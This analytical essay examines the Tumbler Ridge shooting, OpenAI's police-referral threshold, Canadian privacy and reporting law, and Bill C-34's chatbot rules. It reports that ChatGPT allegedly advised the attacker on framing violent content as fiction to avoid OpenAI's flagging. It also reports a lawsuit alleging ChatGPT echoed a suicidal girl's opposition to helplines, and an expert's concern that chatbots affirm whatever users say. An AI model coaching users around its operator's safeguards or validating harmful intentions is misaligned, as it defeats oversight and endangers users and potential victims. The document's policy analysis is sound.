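Prediction also gets harder as the period gets shorter. For psychiatric patients who have just left hospital, Teismann and colleagues estimate about 77 false alarms for every correct prediction of suicide within a year, and about 4,600 for every correct prediction within a day. These figures come from a model, and suicide differs from murder in many ways, but both are harder to predict over a day than over a year because fewer people act in a day. Reviewers applying OpenAI's requirement that a danger be "imminent" must therefore make an especially difficult forecast, unless the user says when the attack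 will happen.

Teismann and colleagues discuss responding instead to how serious someone's thoughts and behaviour already are. Clinicians would then act because doing nothing about a plausible threat to life would be unacceptable, even if they can't say how likely the harm is. A reviewer in June 2025 might have referred Van Rootselaar on that basis. The same reasoning would produce many more wrong referrals, so somebody has to decide how many are acceptable, and no reviewer or software can work that out from the chats.

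### Was it "fundamentally a human error"?

In April, Miller called the failure "fundamentally a human error", rejecting the idea that it was "an AI-alone mistake", Lethbridge News Now reported. People did decide not to call the police. But "human error" suggests that somebody made a mistake while following a sound procedure, and the public evidence doesn't clearly support that.

If reviewers applied OpenAI's threshold correctly, as O'Leary's letter implies, the mistake was in the threshold, which OpenAI set and designed the review around. The company's later decision to loosen the criteria fits this explanation, since it would not need to rewrite a good rule because one employee had misapplied it. But OpenAI may have had other reasons for the change, which it says it began before the attack.

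The Wall Street Journal's sources, however, said that several worried employees urged senior leaders to alert the police and that some thought the chats showed an intent to commit real violence, according to The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*. If they were right, the people closest to the case recognised the danger, their superiors made the mistake, and better training for reviewers would not have changed the outcome.

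Miller's description fits the second account even less well, because its failures included OpenAI's detection system and the chatbot's advice on avoiding safeguards, which Vennavally-Rao reported five months after Miller spoke. Calling these human errors too, because people built both systems, would make the phrase cover almost any software failure.

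## Was Ottawa right to wait before regulating?

On 30 April 2026, Solomon argued that the government should see OpenAI's information before regulating. He had a good case for taking time over a duty to call the police, which Parliament could easily get wrong. He had a much weaker case for delaying a law that would require AI companies to disclose how they decide whether to call. Canada had neither kind of law when OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account.

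### What the law allowed in June 2025

No Canadian statute appears to have required OpenAI to report a threat of violence. The main federal privacy law for businesses, the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), or PIPEDA, did allow the company to report one. Companies generally need a person's consent to share personal information, but two of the Act's exceptions could have covered a call to the RCMP.

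Under the first exception, a company may give information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a breach of the law that "has been, is being or is about to be committed." Under the second, it may give information to anyone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. It must then inform the person concerned in writing "without delay", which could alert someone who is planning an attack.

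Whether the first exception covered Van Rootselaar's chats depends on how one reads them. Employees who believed a real attack was coming could easily have concluded that a crime was "about to be committed". Reviewers who found no credible and imminent planning might have doubted that the exception applied, since writing violent scenarios is not necessarily a crime. OpenAI has publicly attributed its decision to its own threshold and does not seem to have blamed Canadian privacy law.

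Both exceptions use the word "may", so a company that stayed silent broke no reporting rule. A duty to report would remove the risk of privacy complaints that Eby had pointed to, because PIPEDA also permits any disclosure "required by law".

British Columbia has its own private-sector privacy law, which Energeticcity.ca describes as substantially similar to the federal one. Regulators have applied both to OpenAI. In May, after a joint investigation with three provincial counterparts, the federal privacy commissioner found that OpenAI had not complied with Canadian privacy law when it originally trained ChatGPT (Dufresne, 2026, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*). His statement did not cover calls to the police.

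### Where reporting is compulsory

Canada does require internet companies to report one kind of crime. The Government of Canada's *An Act respecting the mandatory reporting of Internet child sexual abuse* (2011) requires a provider to notify police if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is using or has used its service to commit an offence involving child sexual abuse material. The provider must then preserve the related data for 21 days. Nobody can sue a provider for a report made in good faith, and a company that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $10,000 for a first offence and up to $100,000 for a third.

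A legislator could copy most of this into a law on violent threats, but the Act concerns something a user is doing or has already done, and a reviewer can often recognise the material by looking at it. To report a future shooter, the reviewer has to predict what someone will do. If Parliament punished companies for failing to report but protected them when a report was mistaken, they would probably report almost anything doubtful.

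The Act also does not require providers to search for the material. A similar limit in a law on violence would protect privacy, but it would give companies a reason not to look. OpenAI had something to report in June 2025 because it scans conversations, while a rival that scanned nothing would have had no duty to report. Parliament could close this gap by requiring every chatbot company to monitor its users, which is the outcome privacy advocates most want to avoid.

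The 2011 definition of an internet service covers internet access, hosting and email, so it probably does not cover chatbots. Parliament passed a wider definition in 2026, but it had not taken effect by late June, according to the Government of Canada. The same amendments include a power to require the police body that receives the reports to give ministers an annual account of them.

### The psychiatrist's dilemma

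Doctors and lawyers have faced a version of OpenAI's problem for much longer. The leading Canadian case is *Smith v. Jones*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1999. "Jones", a pseudonym, had attacked a sex worker in Vancouver. He told a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer that he had planned to kill her and then others. When the psychiatrist learned that the sentencing judge would not hear his concerns, he asked a court to let him disclose them.

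Communications between a client and a lawyer, or an expert the lawyer hires, have the strongest protection in Canadian law. The Supreme Court still allowed the disclosure. It asked whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the risk was of serious bodily harm or death, and whether the danger was imminent. Alexi's *What is the legal test for establishing litigation privilege?* quotes the court's reasoning that any exception to solicitor-client privilege must also apply to every weaker duty of confidentiality.

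The test resembles OpenAI's old threshold, and it is unclear whether Van Rootselaar's chats would have met it. Justice Peter Cory, writing for the majority, thought a threat against everyone in a city might be too vague, so a user's descriptions of shootings might not qualify if they named no place. But according to *Secrets and Lives*, Renke's commentary on the case, Cory set no time limit, and a danger several years off could count if it was serious and definite enough. On that reading of "imminent", the eight months between the ban and the attack would not by themselves have ruled out a referral.

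The trial judge had held that the psychiatrist must disclose what he knew. British Columbia's Court of Appeal ruled that he could disclose it but did not have to, because the procedure he had used let a court declare his rights but not impose a duty on him. The Supreme Court dismissed a further appeal without clearly settling whether disclosure was mandatory. Renke complained that Cory's language was permissive in some places and mandatory in others.

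Renke also noted that the common law generally imposes no duty to rescue strangers. Quebec is an exception because its human rights charter requires people to help anyone whose life is in peril, if only by calling for aid. That rule would be hard to apply to a decision made in California about a user in British Columbia, months before anyone was in immediate danger.

| Rule | What triggers it | Duty or permission? |
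|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA, breach of the law | Reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a past, current or coming breach | Permission |
| PIPEDA, emergency | A threat to someone's life, health or security | Permission, with written notice to the person concerned |
| 2011 reporting law | Reasonable grounds to believe a user has committed a child sexual abuse material offence on the service | Duty |
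| *Smith v. Jones* | A clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group | Permission; the court left a possible duty unsettled |

California, where the victims' families and the province are suing OpenAI, has gone further. In the 1976 case *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, its highest court held that a therapist who finds that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A court would be taking a considerable step if it extended that duty to a company that reads customers' messages for breaches of its rules, because the company's relationship with a customer is very different from a therapist's with a patient.

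### The bills that lapsed

Ottawa had tried to write broader rules before. Bill C-27 combined the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act with an update to the federal privacy law, and Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, would have regulated large social media services. Both lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

Neither bill would likely have led OpenAI to call the RCMP. C-63 did not expressly include chatbots. Scassa's *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* describes the privacy part of C-27 as dealing with matters such as when a company could use personal data without consent. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar five months after the bills lapsed, so even if Parliament had passed them that January, a new regulator would hardly have been ready.

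### Solomon's argument

Solomon made his case in a few remarks at an event in Ottawa, so any formal version of it involves some reconstruction. It seems to go like this:

1. The government does not know how OpenAI decides when to call the police.
2. Laws written quickly in response to a tragedy tend to be bad.
3. So the government should see OpenAI's information first, and regulate afterwards.

The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that OpenAI's information could change what the law should require and that the information would arrive reasonably soon. Solomon gave no date for either the information or a law, and the Institute was still settling what OpenAI would hand over.

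Solomon had not rejected regulation. Osman reported him saying in February that "all options are on the table", and in March he still had not ruled out a law on police referrals. But when the government published its AI strategy in June, Geist pointed out that Solomon had begun his work on AI by saying the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation. He was inclined to go slowly before the public knew about the banned account. His argument could still be right, but it may have been a convenient defence of the delay rather than the reason for it.

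### Where "hard cases make bad laws" comes from

Solomon said that "hard cases make bad laws" and that "you've got to really be careful about how quickly you're responding", Lethbridge News Now reported. The first remark is an old legal maxim that originally warned against letting sympathy distort the law.

In 1837, an English judge quoted "hard cases make bad law" as a familiar phrase. It came up again five years later in *Winterbottom v. Wright*, where a coach driver, hurt when a mail coach collapsed, sued the man responsible for maintaining it. The driver had no contract with him and lost. Baron Rolfe, one of the judges, admitted that leaving the driver without a remedy was a hardship but thought this should not influence the court. A "hard" case is one where the existing rule hurts someone who deserves better. If the judge bends the rule to help, later courts may have to follow the changed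 rule in cases where it makes no sense.

Courts later moved away from the rule that had defeated the driver's claim. Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, discusses the 1916 New York and 1932 British decisions that let consumers sue manufacturers with whom they had no contract. The driver's hardship had been a sign that the law was flawed. The American jurist Arthur Corbin made a similar point in his 1923 article "Hard Cases Make Good Law", and in the 1970s the English judge Lord Denning wanted the maxim "deleted from our vocabulary".

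Solomon's use is closer to that of US Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in a 1904 dissent that "great cases like hard cases make bad law". He meant cases that arouse such strong immediate interest that feelings distort judgment. The killing of six children after a warning went unreported could have that effect.

### Does the maxim apply to a parliament?

It applies less directly to Parliament than to a court. A judge has to decide the dispute the parties bring, mostly on the evidence they choose to present. Members of Parliament can choose when to act, hear from people with no stake in a particular case, and collect figures on thousands of others. Rachlinski (2006) describes courts as building law one dispute at a time, while legislatures start with general principles that cover future disputes.

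Legislators often start with one terrible story. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The Trouble with Cases*, argue that a vivid case can mislead legislators just as it can mislead judges, because people tend to assume that an example they can easily recall is typical. They list American laws named after victims, such as Megan's Law, which requires released sex offenders to register with local authorities. The Brady Law on gun control followed the shooting of President Reagan's press secretary during an attempt on Reagan's life, though gun control is mostly aimed at professional criminals and domestic violence. Schauer and Zeckhauser think that when a famous case stirs lawmakers to pass a law, the law will probably deal with that case.

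Solomon was therefore entitled to use the maxim. But Schauer and Zeckhauser object to laws based on *unrepresentative* cases, and they accept that a famous case is sometimes typical. So it matters whether Tumbler Ridge was typical of the problem a particular law would address.

Ottawa was not right to wait before imposing a referral duty. Violent talk rarely leads to an attack, but a legislator who has just read about Van Rootselaar will find that hard to keep in mind. The obvious remedy is a threshold low enough to catch her, whatever its effect on everyone else. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept that regulating more strictly than the average case deserves can be the best way to control rare disasters. That argument could support a low threshold, but only if legislators had some idea of how many harmless users would be referred to the police.

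The case for a disclosure duty, by contrast, does not depend on the attack. Any company that scans private conversations and sometimes calls the police has a threshold for calling them, and a regulator would have good reason to see it.

Waiting also did not prevent rules from being written in response to one tragedy, because OpenAI was revising its own referral criteria without hearings or a published draft. In her February letter, O'Leary promised that the company would keep strengthening those criteria "based on the Tumbler Ridge tragedy and the Canadian context."

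### Did Ottawa need to see the threshold first?

Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes (2026), of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, had in effect answered Solomon two months before he spoke. Their brief to Solomon and Miller, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, is dated 24 February, the day OpenAI's staff came to Ottawa.

They thought Solomon was right to summon the company but should not have had to. If Canada had had an online safety regulator with authority over chatbots, the government would already have known how companies flag dangerous content, when they call the police and how they handle referrals across borders. On this view, the government lacked this information because no law required companies to provide it, so Solomon's first premise is true but supports regulating sooner.

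Owen and Hayes wanted Ottawa to bring back an updated version of the lapsed online harms bill, with consumer chatbots expressly included, and to treat it as a priority for the current session. Companies would have to:

- disclose how they flag content and when they contact the police;
- assess the risks their products pose, including violence and self-harm;
- publish plans to reduce those risks;
- meet enforceable design standards for children;
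- answer to an independent regulator that could penalise them.

None of these duties depends on the exact threshold OpenAI used in June 2025. Parliament could require every company to disclose its criteria without first knowing OpenAI's. Owen and Hayes compared these duties with the basic safety standards Canada applies to pharmaceuticals, vehicles and food sold in the country.

Solomon could reply that officials who had studied one company's procedures would write better disclosure rules. A law that only required companies to disclose "policies" might not cover reviewers' training material or the log of changes to the criteria. This is a fair point, but Parliament can leave such details to cabinet. The 2011 law on child sexual abuse material contains the basic duty and lets cabinet make regulations on how companies carry it out. Ministers then settle important questions with less public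 debate, but this would still be more open than a private negotiation with OpenAI.

A second reply is that cooperation can be quicker than legislation, since a minister can ask for documents immediately, while a new regulator may take years to open. That justifies asking OpenAI for help straight away, but not delaying a bill until the company answers. Solomon could have pursued the documents while Miller drafted the law.

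Making the bill wait would also have let OpenAI influence the timetable. The Institute could not compel the company to produce anything, so slow answers would have delayed regulation, even if OpenAI was acting in good faith, and the company would have lost little from the delay. A researcher writing in The Tyee in March described OpenAI as a rational company offering "the minimum viable response to political pressure". If that is correct, keeping up the pressure was the best way to get more from the company.

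### Would a law in 2026 have been hasty?

Solomon's second premise depends on a quick law being a new one, written around a single event. Owen and Hayes had good evidence against this. The old online harms bill already provided for a regulator, a duty to act responsibly and a process for assessing risks. In an earlier submission to the government's AI Strategy Task Force, they had also recommended covering chatbots. They pointed to a separate scandal in January, when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce millions of sexualised images of women and children without consent.

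Other governments had laws that Ottawa could have used as models. Britain's Online Safety Act was in force, and the European Union had its Digital Services Act. A California law that took effect in January required companion chatbots to have safety protocols and crisis referrals for minors, and let families sue. Canada was behind most of its peers, but Owen and Hayes went a little far in calling it the only G7 country without a digital safety regulator or online harms law, since they also acknowledged that federal regulation of platforms had stalled in the United States.

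The strongest argument for waiting is that the old bill was designed for social media, where people mostly post for others to read. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so rules for public posts may not suit them. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, distinguishes between regulating what a chatbot produces and making a company monitor what its users write. Adding chatbots to an old definition could blur that distinction. Drafting rules that keep the two separate would take time, but that work did not depend on OpenAI's files.

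Trade concerns may also have contributed to the delay. Owen and Hayes found it understandable that the government hesitated to regulate American technology companies in the current trade environment, but they thought public safety should come first. Solomon did not mention trade in his reported remarks on 30 April, so it is unclear how much it influenced him.

### The privacy case against a duty to report

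Many people who wanted regulation did not want a broad duty to report. Owen and Hayes warned that such a duty would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily with Charter protections" (the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms). They considered it a last resort because it would apply only once harm was close, and they preferred rules on design and risk that could prevent the danger earlier. They thought OpenAI's worry about sending police to young people's homes was not entirely unreasonable, but that the company should not be the one to settle it.

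Geist's comparison with email reflected a wider worry that a reporting duty could end up covering nearly everything people write, since technology companies also handle text messages and stored documents. He accepted that a report would have been better than a ban in this case, but thought OpenAI should be judged on its processes and whether it followed them. That standard is too lenient if the process itself was bad. Geist partly answered this by proposing that companies be required to publish their standards, and that the government develop uniform ones if these proved too strict. He also wanted annual public totals of reports to police.

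In a May report, the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a legal advocacy group based in Calgary, raised sharper civil liberties concerns. It warned that proposals to regulate or even nationalise AI after the shooting risked bringing Canadians' private conversations with AI "under state surveillance and control". It linked the proposals to Bill C-22, which it described as an attempt to expand the state's access to personal data. These are serious objections to compulsory monitoring and reporting, but they have little force against making OpenAI publish its threshold, which would not expose any user's messages.

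The effect on people who need help is harder to judge. The Tyee's contributor, who studies how AI should respond to vulnerable users, argued that people tell chatbots about their distress because the exchange feels private, and that the most vulnerable may stop if they fear the police. According to the same article, nobody had studied this effect. OpenAI can already refer ChatGPT users to the police, so a legal duty should be compared with the company's present rules. A clear and narrow duty might reassure people more than a secret threshold that the company can change.

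A narrow duty would also spare the police some wasted visits. Parliament could provide for one police unit to receive and sort the reports, as it has for reports of child sexual abuse material, but the unit would need money for staff.

These concerns are the best support for Solomon's caution, although he made a different argument. They suggest that Ottawa should have been slow to create a reporting duty even if OpenAI had handed over every document in February. Those documents could show how the company made decisions, but not how much privacy Canadians should give up for a better chance of stopping an attack.

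### Who wanted what

Eby came closest to demanding the duty that worried Geist when he called for a national threshold. But Parliament could set that threshold as high as OpenAI's and still address Eby's main complaint, that companies should not set their own.

Global News' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman to meet AI minister, B.C. premier over safety changes* (2026) reported that opposition members of parliament called for regulation after the February meeting, but it did not name them or their parties. Solomon therefore faced pressure in parliament to act, but the article does not show whether the opposition wanted disclosure, a reporting duty or something else.

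The federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, did not oppose a duty to report. In a speech in March, he called the debate over whether platforms should have to disclose information "absolutely critical and timely". He said Canada could protect people from "imminent harms" in a way that respected privacy and included "appropriate thresholds", according to Global News. In the reported passage, he did not say what threshold would be appropriate. The word "imminent" raises the same difficulty here as in OpenAI's threshold.

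In early March, The Logic (2026) reported advocates' warnings that bringing AI platforms under Ottawa's online safety laws could endanger Canadians' intimate exchanges with chatbots. The main disagreement was over reports about individual users. Geist opposed a broad reporting duty, while Owen and Hayes wanted a regulator at once, but all three agreed that companies should have to disclose their safety policies and their standards for contacting the police.

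Ottawa could have acted on that agreement in the spring by announcing that the coming bill would make chatbot companies disclose their referral criteria, while leaving a reporting duty for further study. The announcement would have given OpenAI a reason to cooperate with the Institute, since the company would soon have to produce much of the same material.

On 30 April the government had still not decided whether the online harms bill would cover chatbots. Within six weeks it tabled a bill that covered them, before the Institute had finished its review. The delay was short for legislation, and a bill introduced in March would not have been in force by June. But Ottawa evidently did not need all of OpenAI's information before it could regulate. By suggesting otherwise, Solomon gave up some of his leverage over OpenAI while the Institute was still negotiating for the company's files.

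## What would the bill tabled in June 2026 change?

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would make large chatbot companies interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone. They would also have to tell a new regulator how they decide whether to notify the police, and how often they do. The bill would not have required OpenAI to call the police about Van Rootselaar. In early December 2026 it was still before a House of Commons committee, and the regulator did not exist.

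### Would the bill cover ChatGPT?

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), as Miller tabled it on 10 June, defines a chatbot service as an AI system that communicates over the internet, is open to the public in Canada, converses in a human-like way, and generates replies that its developer has not fully scripted. The system must also be "capable of being used" over several sessions to simulate a lasting relationship, such as a friendship or therapy.

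The last feature depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker sells it for. ChatGPT would almost certainly qualify, even though the feature sounds like a description of companion apps.

The rules would apply only to *regulated* chatbots. Cabinet would set the minimum number of users for a chatbot to be regulated, and could add a smaller service if it posed a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. It could also exempt systems that serve only a specified purpose. ChatGPT would almost certainly meet the minimum, but smaller companies cannot yet tell whether the rules would cover them. *Everything at Once*, an early commentary on the bill, found the chatbot rules consistent with emerging standards, except for the uncertainty about whom they cover.

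The bill exempts private messaging on social media, which the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* presents as a privacy protection. The exemption does not cover chatbots, so the law would apply to a conversation with ChatGPT even though the user may consider it as private as a text message.

### What must a chatbot not do?

Under the bill's "duty to act responsibly", chatbot companies would have to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that their chatbots give users harmful content, which the bill divides into seven categories, including incitement to violence and violent extremism. They would also have to reduce the risk that chatbots behave in certain harmful ways, such as posing as a human or a doctor, using manipulative techniques to deepen a user's attachment, or encouraging suicide or serious violence. Users would get a way to report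 such failures and a person at the company to contact.

These duties would cover some of what ChatGPT wrote to Van Rootselaar, including any reply that actively encouraged an attack. They might not cover the part that mattered most, its advice on presenting violent content as fiction so that OpenAI's systems would stop flagging it, because a chatbot can give that advice without encouraging violence. The new regulator could add such advice to the list of harmful behaviour by regulation. The bill has no express duty to detect banned users who return, so it would not clearly have dealt with her second account.

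Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wants Ottawa to go further on chatbots' habit of agreeing with users. "They tend to affirm whatever the user is saying," he said in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), and this can be dangerous for people with delusions. The bill's rule on manipulative techniques covers only part of his concern, because it applies to techniques that build emotional attachment in a way that may lead a user to withdraw from other people or lose touch with reality. A chatbot can agree with a violent user without using such techniques.

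The bill also protects expression less directly on chatbots than on social media. Social media companies would not have to take measures that unreasonably limit what users can express, but the chatbot duties contain no such provision. The regulator would still have to consider freedom of expression when it writes regulations and guidelines.

### Would OpenAI have had to interrupt the chat?

Section 51 of the bill would require a chatbot to "immediately interrupt" a conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is available at that moment, and lets the user talk to a human being. ChatGPT would have had to do this if Van Rootselaar told it that she intended to kill or seriously injure someone.

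According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, her posts in June 2025 described scenarios of gun violence. A scenario doesn't necessarily express an intention, so a user who writes only fiction might never trigger the rule. A California judge has ordered the release of the chat records, which may show whether she ever stated an intention outright.

In another respect, section 51 is broader than the threshold OpenAI used for police referrals. Under it, the danger does not have to be imminent, and the user does not have to name a target or a date. Someone who said they would attack a school next year would have expressed an intention, and the chatbot would have to respond.

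The response, though, is a suggestion to contact a helpline. Nobody at the company would need to read the conversation, and people outside the company would not learn about it. OpenAI went further in June 2025, when human reviewers read Van Rootselaar's posts and banned her. Section 51 could still have been useful, since a ban does not necessarily connect the user with help.

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, told The Canadian Press that the bill was "an important first step" if the government worked out the details well. He wants chatbots to recognise signs of distress, point the user to help and end the conversation. The bill requires them only to interrupt the conversation, and does not settle whether the user can continue it afterwards.

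A lawsuit against OpenAI shows why that could matter. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died by suicide in July 2025, alleges that ChatGPT first directed Alice to seek help and later echoed her opposition to helplines. No court has tested the claim, but if it is right, a single suggestion early in a long series of conversations may do little. Tessari L'Allié thought the proposed rules "would probably have saved many lives" had they been in force. That is possible, but too little is known about how users respond to such interruptions to call it probable.

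Software has to recognise what a user is saying before it can interrupt them, but under section 12, the Act does not require a company to search proactively for harmful content. A company could satisfy both provisions with a chatbot that responds automatically and sends nothing to staff. The company would then have no cases to consider referring to the police, a gap similar to the one in the 2011 law on child sexual abuse material.

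### Would OpenAI have had to call the police?

It would not. The bill deals with notifying the police in three places, and none of them obliges a company to do so.

Section 17 requires the new regulator to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP, what information to send and how to send it. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a much lower threshold than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required in 2025. If guidelines with this lower threshold had been in force then, the employees who reportedly wanted to call the police could have cited them. But the bill does not make it a violation to ignore a guideline, so OpenAI's leaders could still have refused without a penalty.

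Section 58 requires each company to describe the criteria, "if any", it uses for notifying the police. A company that has no criteria and never calls the police could comply by saying so.

The third provision postpones a decision on whether to impose a duty to notify. The responsible minister must start a review of the Act within three years of the relevant section taking effect. The report must examine how well companies' voluntary measures work and recommend whether to make notification compulsory. The minister has up to a year after the review ends to table the report, so a recommendation might not arrive until four years or more after the law comes into force.

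The bill would require companies to disclose their criteria for contacting police only for threats to other people. Voice Online's *New act will prevent children under the age of 16 from having accounts on social media services* was mostly right in describing a duty to be transparent about "reporting thresholds in crisis situations", but it wrongly included cases where users intend to harm themselves.

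Section 52 offers one possible route to a compulsory reporting rule without a new law. It lets the regulator require further measures for situations in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. Read by itself, it might allow a regulation that makes companies call the police. But a court would probably hesitate to read it that way, given the rest of the bill. Parliament would be unlikely to ask for a recommendation on whether to create a reporting duty if the regulator could already impose one. The bill also requires the regulator to consult the privacy commissioner before issuing the police guidelines, but sets no such condition for regulations under section 52.

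Following the guidelines could also put a company in breach of privacy law. A guideline is not a legal requirement, so the company would still need one of PIPEDA's existing exceptions, such as reasonable grounds to *believe* that a crime is about to happen. Grounds to *suspect* a risk are weaker than that, though the emergency exception might cover some cases. The bill does not amend the privacy law or protect companies from lawsuits over mistaken reports, so they would still face much of the risk that Eby wanted a legal duty to remove.

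Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, has asked for a change to the Criminal Code. If Parliament made it a crime to ignore an apparent threat to life, police and prosecutors could enforce the rule without waiting for a new regulator. But prosecutors would have to prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt, and they might have struggled to show that reviewers who saw no imminent danger in June 2025 had committed a crime.

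### Would OpenAI have had to disclose its threshold?

Yes. Companies would have to file a *digital safety plan* with the regulator for each chatbot. The plan must set out the risks the company sees, its measures against them, and how well it thinks they work. It must also include:

- the criteria and processes, if any, for deciding whether to notify the RCMP or another police force;
- the number of times the company notified the police;
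- the name of each force it notified;
- the circumstances of each notification.

If this had been law in 2025, the regulator could have learned OpenAI's threshold before the attack. It could have criticised the threshold or issued guidelines with a lower one, but it probably could not have ordered OpenAI to adopt one.

Companies would have to publish their plans, but the published version would have to omit the circumstances of police notifications and anything that could prejudice a criminal investigation. Companies could also leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial or technical information. OpenAI could argue that this exception covers its detailed instructions for reviewers. The argument would be weaker for the threshold itself, which the company has described publicly several times.

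The plans would improve on OpenAI's October figure of "over 200" referrals worldwide, since a list of the police forces would at least show whether any were Canadian. But companies would not have to give a separate number for each force unless the regulator asked for it. They also would not have to report how many cases their staff considered and decided *not* to refer, a count that would have included Van Rootselaar's case. The regulator could require that count by regulation. It would be one of the more useful additions, because the total number of referrals reveals little about the people a company missed.

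The bill would make a false or misleading statement to the regulator both a violation and an offence, so a company that filed a reassuring plan while doing something else would risk penalties.

### The Digital Safety Commission

The new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, would have three to five full-time members, whom cabinet would appoint for terms of up to five years. Unlike the Institute, it could compel a company to cooperate. It would have the same powers as a superior court to summon witnesses, take evidence under oath and demand documents. Its inspectors could enter premises with a warrant or the occupant's consent, and could require anyone to hand over documents the inspectors considered necessary. If the Commission had reasonable grounds to believe a company was breaking the law, it could order the company to comply and have the Federal Court enforce the order.

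Hearings would normally be public, with exceptions for matters such as privacy and trade secrets. The Commission could also receive users' conversations with a chatbot, and it would usually have to keep them confidential if the company had promised the user confidentiality.

These powers are for checking whether companies comply with the Act, which limits what the Commission could do about a case like Van Rootselaar's. The Act would not require a company to call the police, so the Commission could not penalise it simply for deciding not to call. The Commission could investigate whether the chatbot should have interrupted the conversation, or whether the company applied the criteria in its plan. The second inquiry could well reveal who made the decision and whether anyone overruled the company's investigators.

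Employees could send the Commission information about their company and ask it to keep their names secret. This could have helped the staff who reportedly objected in June 2025, but the bill lets only "a person in Canada" make submissions, which seems to exclude an employee in San Francisco. Parliament could include employees abroad by deleting "in Canada".

The maximum penalties for a company depend on how serious the breach is:

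| Type of breach | Maximum penalty (whichever is greater) |
|---|---|
| Violation, such as failing to carry out a duty in the Act | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue |
| Offence, such as defying an order or misleading the Commission, on summary conviction (the simpler procedure) | $15 million or 4% |
| The same offence, on conviction by indictment (the more serious procedure) | $20 million or 5% |

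For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the three maximums would be $300 million, $400 million and $500 million. The Commission could treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. Companies would have a defence if they showed they took due care to prevent the breach. The bill states that penalties for violations are meant to promote compliance, not to punish.

Those sums are large enough to matter to OpenAI, but collecting them could take years if the company contested them. Its records and decision-makers are mostly outside Canada, and a Canadian warrant doesn't authorize a search of an office in California. The bill partly addresses this by treating remote access to a computer system as entering a place. OpenAI's wish to keep doing business in Canada would probably do more to make it comply.

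### Did ministers tie the bill to the Institute's review?

OpenAI's information does not appear to have shaped the bill. On 30 April, Solomon said that Ottawa needed to see that information before it could regulate. When Miller tabled the bill six weeks later, the Government of Canada (2026) instead justified it on the grounds that "very little" in current law required online services to prevent harm. Miller presented the measures as minimum safeguards that parents expected for their children, according to FIPA's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots*.

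The bill gives the Institute no role, and the government's summary of it does not mention the review. The closest link is a clause that lets the Commission make agreements with federal departments, which could allow it to borrow the Institute's staff or expertise. By default, the minister responsible would be the heritage minister, not Solomon.

The Institute's findings could later help the Commission write guidelines on notifying the RCMP. To write sensible ones, the Commission would need to know how a company's reviewers handle doubtful cases. If the Institute has learned this from OpenAI, and the terms of its access to the files allow it to share what it learned, it could save the Commission months of work.

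### What the bill leaves for later

The bill sets out duties but leaves most of the detail to cabinet and the Commission. They would decide how many users make a chatbot large enough to regulate, when companies must file their plans and what period the plans cover. The bill sets no deadline for the police guidelines.

Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticised the government for leaving dozens of important questions to future regulations. One MP had defended this by claiming that answering them all would make the bill 1,500 pages long, which Geist found implausible. Some delegation makes sense, because Parliament would otherwise have to amend the Act each time the standard for a good crisis service changed. But the bill could set a minimum number of users in one line and a deadline for the police guidelines in another.

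Geist mainly criticized the ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The Commission could exempt services that protect children well enough, but he pointed out that the Commission does not exist yet and that the bill sets no criteria or timeline for exemptions. He expects the ban to take effect first, which would force millions of Canadians to verify their age on services that might later be exempt. The age limit does not apply to chatbots, so it would not have affected Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT, but it has taken up much of the debate on the bill and left less attention for the rules on notifying the police.

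### Where the bill stands

The Parliament of Canada's *C-34* (2026), the official record of the bill's progress, showed no debate by July at second reading, the stage at which MPs debate a bill's general principle. That debate had still not taken place on 23 October, when Griffin (2026) reported in *‘Waiting too long’* that young people were among those asking the government to strengthen the bill.

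The bill then moved quickly, reaching the House of Commons heritage committee by 5 November after three days of debate. The committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November. In *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*, Collins (2026) reported that MPs were keen to proceed, though the Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois wanted more transparency about the new regulator. Conservative MP Rachael Thomas said there were "big questions" about how much authority the regulator would have.

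Witnesses wanted different things. A pediatrician urged MPs to pass the bill quickly, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). OpenMedia, a digital rights group, wanted a more independent Commission, protection for users' rights in the safety plans, and a new approach to age checks, according to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*.

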